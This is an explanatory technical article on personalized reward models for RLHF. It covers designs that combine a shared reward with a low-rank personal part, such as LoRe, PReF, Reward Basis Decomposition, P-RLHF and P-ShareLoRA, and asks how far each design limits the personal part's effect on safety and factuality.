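# Personalized Reward Models with a Shared Base and a Low-Rank Personal Part: How They Work and How Far They Limit the Personal Part

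## What is a reward model with a shared part and a personal part?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a possible response and returns a number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like that response. Developers use these rewards to train chatbots. Most reward models give a response the same reward for every user, while a personalized reward model gives a reward that also depends on the user. Many recent designs combine a shared part, which is the same for every user, with a personal part, which corrects the reward for one user. Developers hope that a small correction can account for a person's preferences about length, tone and emphasis without changing how the model judges things people ought not to differ on, such as whether an answer is true or dangerous.

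### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Second, they collect people's preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Third, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one of several training stages. It mostly shapes style and other preferences that are hard to write down, while another stage trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can check.

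People compare responses because comparing is easier than writing an ideal answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey that shares Lambert's title, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. Written as a pair, the example gives the reward model only a preferred answer and a rejected one to learn from, without scores.

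To get from choices to scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x,y₁) and r(x,y₂), it puts the probability that a person prefers y₁ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(margin) summed over all comparisons. A comparison adds about 0.05 to this sum if the model scores the chosen response 3 points higher than the other response, and about 3.05 if it scores it 3 points lower.

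The last step needs a brake. A language model that chases reward without limit drifts towards odd responses on which the reward model is unreliable. Developers therefore maximize the average reward minus β times the divergence of the trained model from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this step. The divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is an average over the trained model's own responses: it takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become than it was under the reference. The number β sets the price of drifting. In this setting researchers call the language model a policy and write π(y|x) for the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a training method without a separate reward model:

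π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescales them to sum to one. Real training only approximates this policy. The rescaling cancels when we compare two responses, so the odds of y₁ against y₂ are the reference odds times exp(margin/β). When β is small, even a modest margin can therefore make one response almost certain to be chosen over the other.

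Both formulas depend only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. If we add 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt, the margins stay the same, and so do the Bradley–Terry probabilities. In the policy formula, every response to that prompt gains the same factor exp(5/β), which the rescaling removes. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The raw size of a personal part is therefore a poor measure of its effect. A correction of +5 on every response to a prompt has no effect, while a correction of +0.4 on one response and −0.4 on another may change which of the two has the higher reward.

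### The split

The simplest way to write a personalized reward is as a sum:

r_u(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + δ_u(x,y).

Here r_0 is the shared part and δ_u is the personal part, or residual, for user u. For example, if a user likes short answers, the personal part might add 0.4 to the score of a short response and subtract 0.4 from the score of a long one.

| Prompt | Response | r_0 | δ_u | r_u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
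| How do I descale a kettle? | Ten-step guide | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| How do I descale a kettle? | Two lines on vinegar | 1.7 | +0.4 | 2.1 |
| Can I add bleach to the vinegar? | Long explanation that the mixture gives off chlorine gas | 3.0 | −0.4 | 2.6 |
| Can I add bleach to the vinegar? | "Yes, a splash helps" | −1.0 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

On the kettle question, the shared part puts the guide ahead by 0.3. The personal part shifts the margin by 0.8 towards brevity, so the two-line answer now leads by 0.5, and the predicted chance that this user picks the guide falls from 57% to 38%. On the bleach question, the same shift reduces the warning's lead from 4.0 to 3.2, and the predicted chance that the user picks the warning falls only from 98% to 96%. The personal part can reverse a choice only where its own margin exceeds the shared one. The design's appeal depends on this limit and on the assumption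 that the shared margins are large where it matters.

Some designs compute the reward as an explicit sum of the two parts. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fit a term for the population and a deviation for each user, so setting all deviations to zero leaves an ordinary reward model for everybody. In other designs the personal part is inside the network, for instance as a vector that the model receives along with the text, so it has no separate term. One can still define δ_u in these designs as the score with the user's information minus the score without it.

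### Embeddings, rank and LoRA adapters

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent something. When a language model processes a prompt and response, its last layer produces an embedding whose length depends on the model. It has 768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B, and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B. A reward model can turn the embedding into a score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. These weights, called the reward head, define a direction in the space of embeddings, and a response scores higher the further its embedding lies along that direction. Eldagla and colleagues take embeddings of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model, keep that model frozen, and learn only new directions. A network can also take a user embedding as input, which is a learned vector that represents one person.

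Rank measures how many independent patterns a table of numbers contains. A table of rewards could have a row for every user and a column for every response, with each cell holding that user's reward for that response. If people differed only in how much they valued brevity and warmth, every row would be a mixture of two rows, the brevity scores and the warmth scores, and the table would have rank 2 however many users it listed. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from this picture, which comes from older work on ranking products for many customers. A table of 1,000 users and 10,000 responses has ten million cells, but at rank 5 it can be written with only 55,000 numbers, five per user and five per response. Even a few comparisons from one person can be informative because they need to settle only five numbers. There are far too many possible responses to list as columns, so *LoRe*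 replaces the columns with a function that computes each response's five scores from its text.

The same idea applies to the weights inside a network. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves a large weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds to it a product BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full retraining changes about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank 8 adapter has only 65,536. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start B at zero, so the adapted network behaves exactly like the original before training, and a personal part of this kind starts with no correction. Giving each user a set of weights would be impractical without the storage this saves. They calculated that a hundred separately retrained copies of GPT-3 would fill about 35 terabytes, while one copy with a hundred adapters would fill about 354 gigabytes.

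### Why designers split the reward

Users usually supply too few comparisons to train a separate reward model for each one without a shared part. Eldagla and colleagues counted a median of 225 comparisons per user in a sample from Community Alignment, a large preference dataset, after excluding users with fewer than 50. PRISM's test split has a median of 15 per user. A direction over 4,096 numbers has 4,096 unknowns, so many directions will fit a few hundred choices perfectly but predict new ones badly. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this overfitting as the reason against separate models. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did find separate models a strong baseline, but its three datasets each had between 53,000 and 333,000 samples for five to eight users, some of them simulated, and hardly any real user will supply that much data.

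The opposite approach is to fit one reward to everyone's pooled choices. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove that, on the training data, a sufficiently flexible pooled model predicts each response with a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. If many people judge the same pair and 70% choose the first response, the model assigns that response a probability of 70%. This prediction is off by 30 percentage points for a user who always chooses the first response and by 70 for one who always chooses the second, and the difference between these errors grows with the majority. Li and colleagues call this majority voting. The reward still reflects the minority's size, since a 70% share corresponds to a margin of only 0.85, but the policy rarely produces the response the minority prefers. With β at 0.1 and a reference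 model that gives both responses equally often, the formula above makes the majority's response about 4,800 times as likely as the other.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give an example in which 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A system that treats all users alike can either disappoint 49% of them every time or mix the answers and disappoint everyone about half the time. A system that can distinguish between them can give each person the answer they prefer. As they acknowledge, this advantage depends on disagreement. Where people agree, personalization gains nothing, and personalized models, being a larger family, generally need more data to reach the same accuracy. The practical benefit is also unsettled. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites some studies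 that report gains from personalization and others in which ordinary reward models did as well or better.

A split reward is a compromise between these approaches. All users' comparisons train the shared part, so one user's few comparisons only have to determine a correction. The second motive is safety. Li and colleagues suggest that the shared part can be understood as people's common preferences on matters like factuality and safety, and the personal part as individual taste. If that were so, keeping the personal part small would protect those common preferences. The concern has some basis, since Dong and colleagues report that fitting reward models to individuals lowered scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%, a loss they call the personalization tax.

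But the suggestion is an interpretation, and nothing in the training enforces it. The loss function uses people's choices, without labels showing whether they chose for safety or taste. If enough people like long answers, that preference goes into the shared part as readily as a concern for truth. If few of the comparisons involved bleach, the shared margin on bleach may be small.

### What "bounded" can mean

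Papers on these models often call the personal part small or bounded, but do not all mean the same thing. The limit may apply to its parameters, to the reward differences it produces, or to the change in the trained policy. Deriving each limit from the previous one requires an extra number, which a paper may assume, measure or leave out.

A bound on parameters limits the size of the numbers stored for a user. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's adapter to have a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at most a constant B. This limits rewards only because the paper also assumes that the score changes by at most L₁ for each unit of change in the parameters. The personal part can then move any one score by at most L₁ times B. If L₁ is large, as it may be in a deep network, this limit is too loose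 to be useful. A small personal part can also have a large effect when there is no network between it and the score. If the personal part is a direction of length 0.05 and the embeddings of two responses lie 40 apart, the personal margin can reach 2, which is more than enough to reverse the kettle answer.

A bound on reward differences limits the personal margin δ_u(x,y₁) − δ_u(x,y₂). If this margin never exceeds 0.8 in size, the personal part cannot reverse the shared model's preference for any user when the shared margin is above 0.8, however the personal part is built. Keeping each correction between −0.4 and +0.4 allows a personal margin of 0.8, twice the limit on a single correction, because one response's reward can go up while the other's goes down.

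A bound on the policy limits how far the probabilities of responses can move, which is what a user would notice. The effect of a personal margin depends heavily on β. A margin of 0.8 multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(0.8/β), which is about 5 when β is 0.5 and about 3,000 when β is 0.1. In the bleach example, if β is 0.5 and the reference model gives both responses equally often, the best policy under the shared reward alone gives the warning about 2,980 times for every time it recommends the bleach. Adding the personal part lowers that ratio to about 600 to 1, so the warning is still much more likely, but the dangerous response is about five times as likely as it was before.

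## How do models work in which each user weights a common set of reward functions?

The most compact personalized reward models store only a short list of numbers for each user. All users share K basis reward functions, R₁ to R_K, each of which scores any response to any prompt. User u has K user weights, which set how much each function counts for that person:

r_u(x,y) = w_u1·R₁(x,y) + … + w_uK·R_K(x,y).

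Suppose R₁ scores brevity and R₂ scores warmth. A terse answer gets 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, and a chatty one gets 0 and 3. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives the terse answer a reward of 1.6 and the chatty one 0.6. A user with weights 0.3 and 0.7 gives them 0.6 and 2.1. In real models, the basis functions have no such names. Training finds the functions and the weights together from people's choices, using a method that researchers first developed for recommending products.

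### Collaborative ranking

Collaborative ranking uses many people's comparisons to predict how one person would rank items that this person has never compared. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, fit a low-rank table of scores for users and items, on the assumption that each person judges all the items by the same few features. Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, make the same assumption, under which each user's row is a mixture of r common rows. With N users and M items, the table X then factors into

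X = WR.

W holds r weights for each user, and R holds r scores for each item. Each row of R lists one basis reward function's scores for all the items.

The data are choices between two items, and both papers use the Bradley–Terry model to connect these choices to unobserved scores. Choices depend only on differences between scores, so Lu and Negahban fix the overall level by requiring each row to sum to zero.

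Sharing greatly reduces the number of comparisons each person must supply. Park and colleagues prove that, with N users and M responses, about r(1 + M/N) comparisons per user are necessary and, apart from logarithmic factors, sufficient. For a rank 5 table of 1,000 users and 10,000 responses, this is 55 per user, which equals the number of unknowns per user because W and R together hold 55,000 numbers. Adding users lowers the figure towards 5, because the comparisons needed to estimate the response scores are spread over more people. For a person modelled alone, the number needed grows slightly faster than the number of responses. The logarithmic factor in this example is about 87, so the result is more useful for showing how the requirement scales than for predicting how many comparisons are needed. The result also assumes that the comparisons are spread fairly evenly over users and responses.

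Finding the best table of a fixed rank r is computationally intractable in general, so Park and colleagues alternate between two easier problems. They hold the item scores fixed and fit each user's weights separately, with only r unknowns per user. Then they hold the weights fixed and fit the item scores. Chatbot designs use the first step for each new user.

### LoRe

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, computes the basis scores from a response's text, since a chatbot has too many possible responses to list in a table. An existing reward model first turns the prompt and response into an embedding e(x,y) of 4,096 numbers. This model stays frozen. A learned matrix A with K rows and 4,096 columns then turns the embedding into K scores:

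R(x,y) = A·e(x,y).

Each row of A works like the head of an ordinary reward model, so LoRe has K heads instead of one. Bose and colleagues also describe more flexible versions that replace A with a small neural network or add LoRA adapters to the earlier layers, but they use the plain matrix in all their experiments.

The user's weights then combine the K scores into one reward. In LoRe, the weights must be nonnegative and sum to one, so a user's reward is a weighted average of the basis functions. LoRe enforces this with a softmax. It stores K unrestricted numbers a₁ to a_K for each user and sets each weight to w_k = exp(a_k) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K)).

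Training fits A and everyone's weights together by minimizing

Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ log(1 + exp(−w_uᵀA[e(x,y⁺) − e(x,y⁻)])),

where y⁺ is the response that user u chose, y⁻ is the one the user rejected, and n_u is the number of comparisons from that user. The inner term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied to the user's own margin. Dividing by n_u gives each person equal influence, whether they made five comparisons or five hundred. Within a user's comparisons, each one changes row k of A in proportion to w_uk, so the people who put most weight on a function do most to shape it.

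For a new user, LoRe keeps A fixed and minimizes the same loss over that user's weights alone, sometimes with very little data. New users supplied 3.87 comparisons each on average in the tests on PRISM, and 50 each in a dataset of Reddit summaries.

The model has 4,096K + KN trainable numbers for N users. With K = 5 and 1,000 users, that is 20,480 in the shared matrix and 5,000 in the weights. Each additional user adds five weights, only four of which are free because the five must sum to one. Separate heads for 1,000 users would have about 4.1 million trainable numbers. Bose and colleagues choose K between 2 and 50 by testing predictions on held-out comparisons.

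LoRe's released code differs from this description in ways that matter to anyone using it. Eldagla and colleagues report that the code can add a penalty, absent from the published loss, that pulls the basis functions towards the pretrained head. Because of a loading error, it pulled them towards a column from an internal layer instead. The code also passed the chosen response to the model as clean text but the rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks. The brackets identified the rejected response every time, and all K functions learned to detect them. These faults are in the code and do not count against the method, but they illustrate that a basis function will learn to detect anything that predicts choices, even if it has nothing to do with taste.

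### Reward factorization and reward features

Two other teams proposed the same architecture at about the same time. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF, and Barreto and colleagues call theirs a reward-feature model. Both let a weight take any value, positive or negative. They differ mainly in how they learn the reward functions and how they question a new user.

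| | LoRe | PReF | Reward-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the K scores | One learned matrix on a frozen reward model | Language model of 0.5 billion parameters with K outputs | Language model of 2 billion parameters with K outputs |
| Usual K | 2 to 50, by validation | 6 or 8 | 32 |
| User weights | Nonnegative, sum to one | Any sign, with a ridge penalty | Any sign |
| New user's comparisons | Whatever the dataset holds | Chosen one at a time | Drawn at random |
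| Comparisons per new user | About 4 to 50 | About 10 to 20 | Mostly 10 to 90 |

The loss multiplies the weights by the reward functions, so training can settle on many different solutions depending on where it starts. To address this, PReF takes its starting values from a table of users' choices, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. Singular value decomposition finds a close rank K approximation to the table, whose two factors serve as starting values for the weights and scores. The network first learns to reproduce these scores, then trains together with the weights on the Bradley–Terry loss plus a ridge penalty on the weights. When Shenfeld and colleagues left out either the starting values or the penalty, results varied more between training runs.

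This procedure needs many people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants did not do. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate the 1,500 participants, with 50 of them judging each pair, and even this filled only about 3% of the table. For another dataset, they gave 84 simulated users two traits each, such as a liking for concise or for formal answers. GPT-4 then labeled the main directions of the learned functions, based on the responses that scored highest and lowest along them. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", so training had recovered some of the assigned traits. But functions learned this way reflect a language model's simulation of people's tastes, which may differ from their actual tastes.

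For a new user, PReF keeps the functions fixed and fits the weights by logistic regression with a ridge penalty. It chooses each question to settle what the earlier answers have left open. Let φ be the list of K differences between the basis scores of two responses. After each answer the method computes

H = Σ p(1−p)·φφᵀ + c·I,

where the sum runs over the questions so far, p is the predicted probability that the user picks the first response, c is the strength of the ridge penalty, and I is the identity matrix. H is large in directions that the questions have already explored. The next question is the pair with the largest value of √(φᵀH⁻¹φ).

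In the brevity and warmth example, a user might have answered three questions whose responses differed by 2 in brevity and not at all in warmth, with p close to 0.5 each time. If c is 1, H is 3 × 0.25 × 4 + 1 = 4 for brevity and 1 for warmth. A new pair that differs only by 1 in brevity then has an uncertainty of 0.5, and one that differs only by 1 in warmth has an uncertainty of 1, so PReF presents the second pair. It can also have a language model write two responses that differ along the least explored direction. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen by uncertainty were as informative as more than 40 random ones, and 28 human volunteers later answered 15 such questions each. The calculation covers only uncertainty about the weights, so it does not detect when a user cares about something that none of the K functions measures.

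Barreto and colleagues focus more on where the reward functions come from. They trained a whole language model on comparisons labeled with an anonymous ID for the person who made them. To test whether the labels matter, they also trained an ordinary reward model without them, then fitted a personal head to its 1,024 internal features for each new user. The personal heads did about as well as the ordinary model with no personalization. They conclude that features learned from pooled choices miss what people disagree about. The test is suggestive at most, because each head had to learn 1,024 weights from ten comparisons, and too little data could have produced the same result. Their conclusion matters for LoRe because its frozen embeddings come from a reward model trained on pooled choices.

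Barreto and colleagues also consider how to collect the training data. They prove a bound on the gap between a model's loss on its training comparisons and its loss over the whole population. The bound goes to zero as the number of raters grows, but with a fixed number of raters it levels off above zero, however many comparisons each one makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different rater. But one comparison barely constrains a rater's own weights, which the model also has to learn. Barreto and colleagues present the result as a guide to the trade-off between more raters and more comparisons per rater.

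Once a user's weights are known, the reward can steer a chatbot without retraining it for that user. The simplest way is to generate several responses and return the one with the highest reward. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 candidates, and Shenfeld and colleagues did it with GPT-4o, which they could not retrain. Bose and colleagues suggest training K language models, one for each basis function, and mixing them according to the user's weights. If each model is the best policy for its own function, then raising each model's probability for a response to the power of the user's weight for that function, multiplying the results and rescaling gives exactly the best policy for that user. The weights must sum to one, as they do in LoRe, because otherwise the reference model's probability would be raised to a power other than one.

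### Where is the shared part?

LoRe, PReF and the reward-feature model share their basis functions, but none of them contains a separate reward that applies to everyone. One can still calculate a shared part after training. If w̄ is the average of all the users' weights, then

r_u(x,y) = w̄ᵀR(x,y) + (w_u − w̄)ᵀR(x,y).

The first term is the shared part, which is the same for every user, and the second is a personal part that averages to zero over the population. The shared part therefore depends on the group of users as well as on the model. Suppose three users have weights (0.7, 0.3), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.7). The average is (0.4, 0.6), and the first user's deviation is (0.3, −0.3). If a fourth user joins with weights (0.8, 0.2), the average moves to (0.5, 0.5) and the first user's deviation shrinks to (0.2, −0.2), even though that user's rewards have not changed.

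Because of the missing term, neither PReF's nor LoRe's fitting rule makes a user who has not yet made any comparisons resemble the average user. PReF's ridge penalty pulls the weights towards zero. With no comparisons to offset it, every weight and every reward is zero, so the model predicts that the user is indifferent between a careful answer and a dangerous one. LoRe's loss has no terms for such a user, so any weights that sum to one fit equally well.

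Cai and colleagues come closer to an explicit shared part. Their model also gives each user weights on common basis functions, but every user's weights start from the same learned values. An inner loop adapts these starting weights to one user's comparisons in one or a few training steps. An outer loop adjusts the starting weights and the basis functions so that the adapted weights work well across users. A new user with no comparisons keeps the starting weights, and the personal part is the change from those weights. The starting weights need not match the average user's, because they are trained for how well users can adapt from them.

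Developers could also protect common standards by adding functions by hand. Barreto and colleagues suggest that developers could easily include features for agreed measures such as safety and factuality. Adding a safety feature lets every user's reward include safety, but does not fix its weight. If the model fits that weight to a user's comparisons, as it does the other weights, the safety weight can end up small or negative.

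### Reward Basis Decomposition

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method of Eldagla and colleagues, writes the shared part into the model. It starts from the same frozen embeddings as LoRe and splits each user's weights into two terms:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u, so that r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀV(w̄ + δ_u).

V is a 4,096 by K matrix whose columns are the basis directions, and it plays the role of LoRe's A turned on its side. Here δ_u is a list of K weights, and the personal part of the reward is the score e(x,y)ᵀVδ_u that these weights produce. All the weights may be positive or negative. Write Δ for the embedding of the chosen response minus the embedding of the rejected one, and n for the total number of comparisons. Training then minimizes

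−(1/n) Σ log σ(ΔᵀV(w̄ + δ_u)) + λ_pop‖Vw̄‖² + (λ_δ/N) Σ_u ‖Vδ_u‖².

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss pooled over all comparisons, so users who made more comparisons have more influence on it, unlike in LoRe. The other two terms are ridge penalties on the shared direction Vw̄ and on each user's deviation Vδ_u. They apply to the directions because training could reduce a penalty on the weights alone without changing any reward, by halving every weight and doubling V.

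The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the sum w̄ + δ_u, so the penalties alone determine how the sum is split. For given total weights, a short calculation shows that the combined penalty is smallest when w̄ equals the users' average total weights multiplied by λ_δ/(λ_pop + λ_δ). Eldagla and colleagues analysed models with λ_δ at 10 and λ_pop at 0.01, which makes this factor 0.999. At the optimum, w̄ is therefore almost exactly the average one could calculate for LoRe after training. The new design changes what happens to users with little data. For a new user, V and w̄ stay fixed and training fits only δ_u, which the penalty pulls towards zero, so someone who has made no comparisons gets the population's reward.

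The model takes little compute to fit. At K = 8, V has 32,768 numbers, w̄ has 8, and the deviations of 200 users have 1,600 in total. Once the embeddings are computed, fitting takes about three minutes without a GPU.

### One signed direction or two nonnegative ones

A model that allows negative weights can need fewer reward functions to represent users who disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who prefers a formal response to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. A pooled reward model averages their choices and gives both responses nearly the same score. Let v be a function that gives the formal response +1 and the casual response −1. A model can represent both users with v alone by giving it a positive weight for the first user and a negative weight for the second. If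 weights can't be negative, the model needs another function that scores the casual response higher.

| Basis functions | Weights of user A | Weights of user B | Chance that A picks formal | Chance that B picks formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, nonnegative weights summing to one | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| One (v), signed weights | +1 | −1 | 88% | 12% |
| Two (v and −v), nonnegative weights summing to one | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 88% | 12% |

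In the first row both users must have a weight of 1, so they have the same reward whatever the function is. If each always chooses their favourite style, training can do no better than shrink the function to zero and predict a 50% chance of either choice for both users. Signed weights solve this because a negative weight reverses v for user B. If weights must be nonnegative, the model needs −v as a second function. Weights of a on v and 1 − a on −v then give a reward of (2a − 1)v, which favours casual style most strongly at a = 0, neither style at a = 0.5, and formal style most strongly at a = 1.

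Eldagla and colleagues describe this as an equivalence, since one direction with a signed weight and two opposite directions with nonnegative weights can both reach every multiple of v. LoRe's weights must also sum to one, so they can reach only multiples between −1 and 1, and a stronger preference requires a longer v, which all users share. Nonnegative weights that sum to one limit the size of a preference in this way, but the limit does not affect which of the two responses the model ranks first.

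Eldagla and colleagues tested the prediction on 60 synthetic users with known likes and dislikes. All 60 judged the same pool of 1,200 responses, and for 37% of distinct pairs at least two users made opposite choices. With one basis function, LoRe correctly predicted 51% of held-out choices, about as good as guessing, while Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 89%. LoRe also reached 89% with two basis functions.

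Signed weights have less of an advantage when people agree on some things. Suppose both users want accurate answers and disagree only about formality. LoRe can learn the functions "accuracy plus formality" and "accuracy minus formality" and give each user one of them. The average of the two is accuracy alone, which each user gets in full whatever their weights. Reward Basis Decomposition also needs two directions, one for accuracy, with a shared weight of 1, and one for formality, with personal weights of +1 and −1. In general, K functions with weights that sum to one are equivalent to a fixed common function plus K − 1 directions in which users can differ. Signed weights save a function only when the common function is zero or lies along those directions.

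Allowing negative weights can also be unsafe when there is only one reward function (K = 1). Every user's reward is then a multiple of that function, so a negative total weight reverses all of its rankings. If the function combines formality with accuracy, a user who dislikes formal answers gets a reward that also favours false ones. Eldagla and colleagues found such reversals in 13 of 1,000 user fits on Community Alignment at K = 1.

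## How do models work that put the personal part inside the network?

The models above first compute a few scores for a response. The personal part of the reward is then a sum of these scores, weighted for each user. Other designs use information about the user earlier, while the network is still processing the text. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides these designs into two groups. Embedding-based methods give the network an extra input vector that represents the user, and parameter-based methods change some of the network's weights for each user. In both groups, a user's reward no longer has to be a mixture of K fixed scores, which makes the models more flexible but the personal part harder to measure.

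### A user embedding in front of the prompt

P-RLHF (personalized RLHF), the method of Li and colleagues, adds information about the user to the model's input. A language model first turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector. P-RLHF puts a few extra vectors in front of these. The extra vectors don't correspond to words, and training sets their values directly, a technique called soft prompting. Li and colleagues mostly used ten vectors per user. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, a user's embedding has 40,960, whereas LoRe may store only five weights per user.

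The embedding of user i is a sum:

e_i = e_0 + o_i.

Here e_0 is the same for everyone and o_i is a personal offset. A new user has no offset yet, so the model uses e_0 alone. Users can also describe themselves in writing, and the model then processes the description along with the embedding. In another version, each user's embedding is a weighted sum of K shared embeddings, which applies LoRe's idea to the network's input instead of its scores.

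To train a reward model this way, Li and colleagues minimize the average over all comparisons of

−α log σ(r(x,y⁺;e_i) − r(x,y⁻;e_i)) − (1−α) log σ(r(x,y⁺;e_0) − r(x,y⁻;e_0)),

where α lies between 0 and 1. The term with e_i trains the model to predict a choice given the identity of the person who made it. The term with e_0 trains it to predict the same choice without that information, so e_0 learns from everyone's pooled choices. If α is 1, the e_0 term disappears, and training never uses e_0 without an offset. When Li and colleagues tried this, accuracy for unseen users fluctuated widely during training, although it ended up about as high as with α at 0.5.

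In experiments, they used the same mixture of terms to train a language model by direct preference optimization, without a separate reward model. The language model implies a reward for each response, equal to β times the logarithm of the response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model.

### What α leaves unlimited

A low α does not keep users close to e_0, because the loss has no penalty for a large offset. The offset o_i appears only in the term with e_i, and α only multiplies that term. If e_0 and the network's weights stay fixed, the best offset is the same at α = 0.1 as at α = 0.9, since multiplying a function by a positive constant doesn't change where its minimum is. A low α can still weaken personalization indirectly, because both terms train the same network and it may come to respond less to offsets.

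Some users also choose so consistently, for example by always picking the shorter response, that a larger margin in favour of their choice always reduces the loss a little further.

Li and colleagues tested this case with summaries of Reddit posts. They took the data of ten real workers and replaced their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. With α at 0.5, the trained model wrote empty summaries for those three, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as the ideal behaviour for the simulated preference. Someone who is certain to choose the shorter response has an infinite margin in its favour, and no response is shorter than an empty one. But real people who like short summaries don't want empty ones. The simulated workers had chosen only between ordinary summaries, and nothing in the loss stopped the model from extending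 their preference to empty ones.

Li and colleagues' suggestion about factuality and safety refers to e_0, and the same experiment gives some evidence of what this vector learns. With e_0 alone, the model wrote long summaries, much like a model trained without personalization. The seven workers who preferred long summaries had supplied 71% of the comparisons. So e_0 had learned the majority's preference about length, which was what the workers disagreed about.

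Li and colleagues did not test whether e_0 also captures factuality or safety, and they did not measure whether responses were true or safe, with or without an offset. In their other experiments, GPT-4 judged how well responses matched six preference profiles, such as concise or unfriendly, and GPT-4o simulated PRISM participants choosing between responses.

### A personal change to the weights

P-RLHF uses the same network weights for everyone. P-ShareLoRA, the method of Liu and colleagues, gives each user a different version of some weight matrices:

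Θ_i = Θ_init + B·W_i.

Θ_init contains the pretrained weights, which stay frozen. B and W_i are the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter. All users share B, and each user has a separate W_i. W_i reduces the layer's input vector to k numbers, and B turns these into a change in the layer's output. Users therefore share the k directions in which the output can change, but differ in which inputs cause a change. In the experiments, k was 32, and the adapters changed only the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others.

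Sharing B saves about half the storage. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and k = 32, B has 131,072 numbers, as does each W_i. A thousand users then need 131 million numbers, compared with 262 million for separate adapters. Earlier researchers had found that the other matrix, which takes the layer's input, varies less between tasks, and had shared that one instead. Liu and colleagues tried both and found that sharing B gave better predictions for all five workers in their data.

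It's tempting to treat B·W_i as the personal part, but it also contains changes that all users have in common. Because Θ_init stays frozen, the adapter has to hold everything it learns from the comparisons, including what makes a summary good in everyone's eyes. As with LoRe's weights, subtracting the users' average W̄ separates the common change from the personal one:

B·W_i = B·W̄ + B·(W_i − W̄).

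If all users had the same tastes, every W_i could be identical, and B·W_i could be large without any of it being personal.

In two of the three training procedures they tried, Liu and colleagues deliberately started all users from a common change. A warm-up phase trains a single adapter on everyone's comparisons, then copies its second matrix to each user as the starting W_i, so B·W_i is initially the same for all users. The theory's limit on the norm of B·W_i therefore covers the common and personal changes together. The warm-up takes two of the three epochs (passes through the data) in one procedure and 0.3 of an epoch in the other. The long warm-up gave the best predictions on GPT-J 6B, and the short one gave the best on Llama-3 8B.

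In theory, the main benefit of sharing is that each user has to supply less data. Liu and colleagues prove how many comparisons per user are enough to bring the users' policies, on average, within a given distance of the best ones. This number grows with d₁·d₂ for full retraining of a d₁ by d₂ matrix, and with k·d₁/N + k·d₂ for P-ShareLoRA, where N is the number of users. Everyone's comparisons help to learn B, but each W_i has to be learned from that person's own comparisons. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with k = 32 and five users, the P-ShareLoRA expression is about a hundredth of the one for full retraining. Because the formulas leave out constants, they show how the required number of comparisons scales but can't be used to calculate it.

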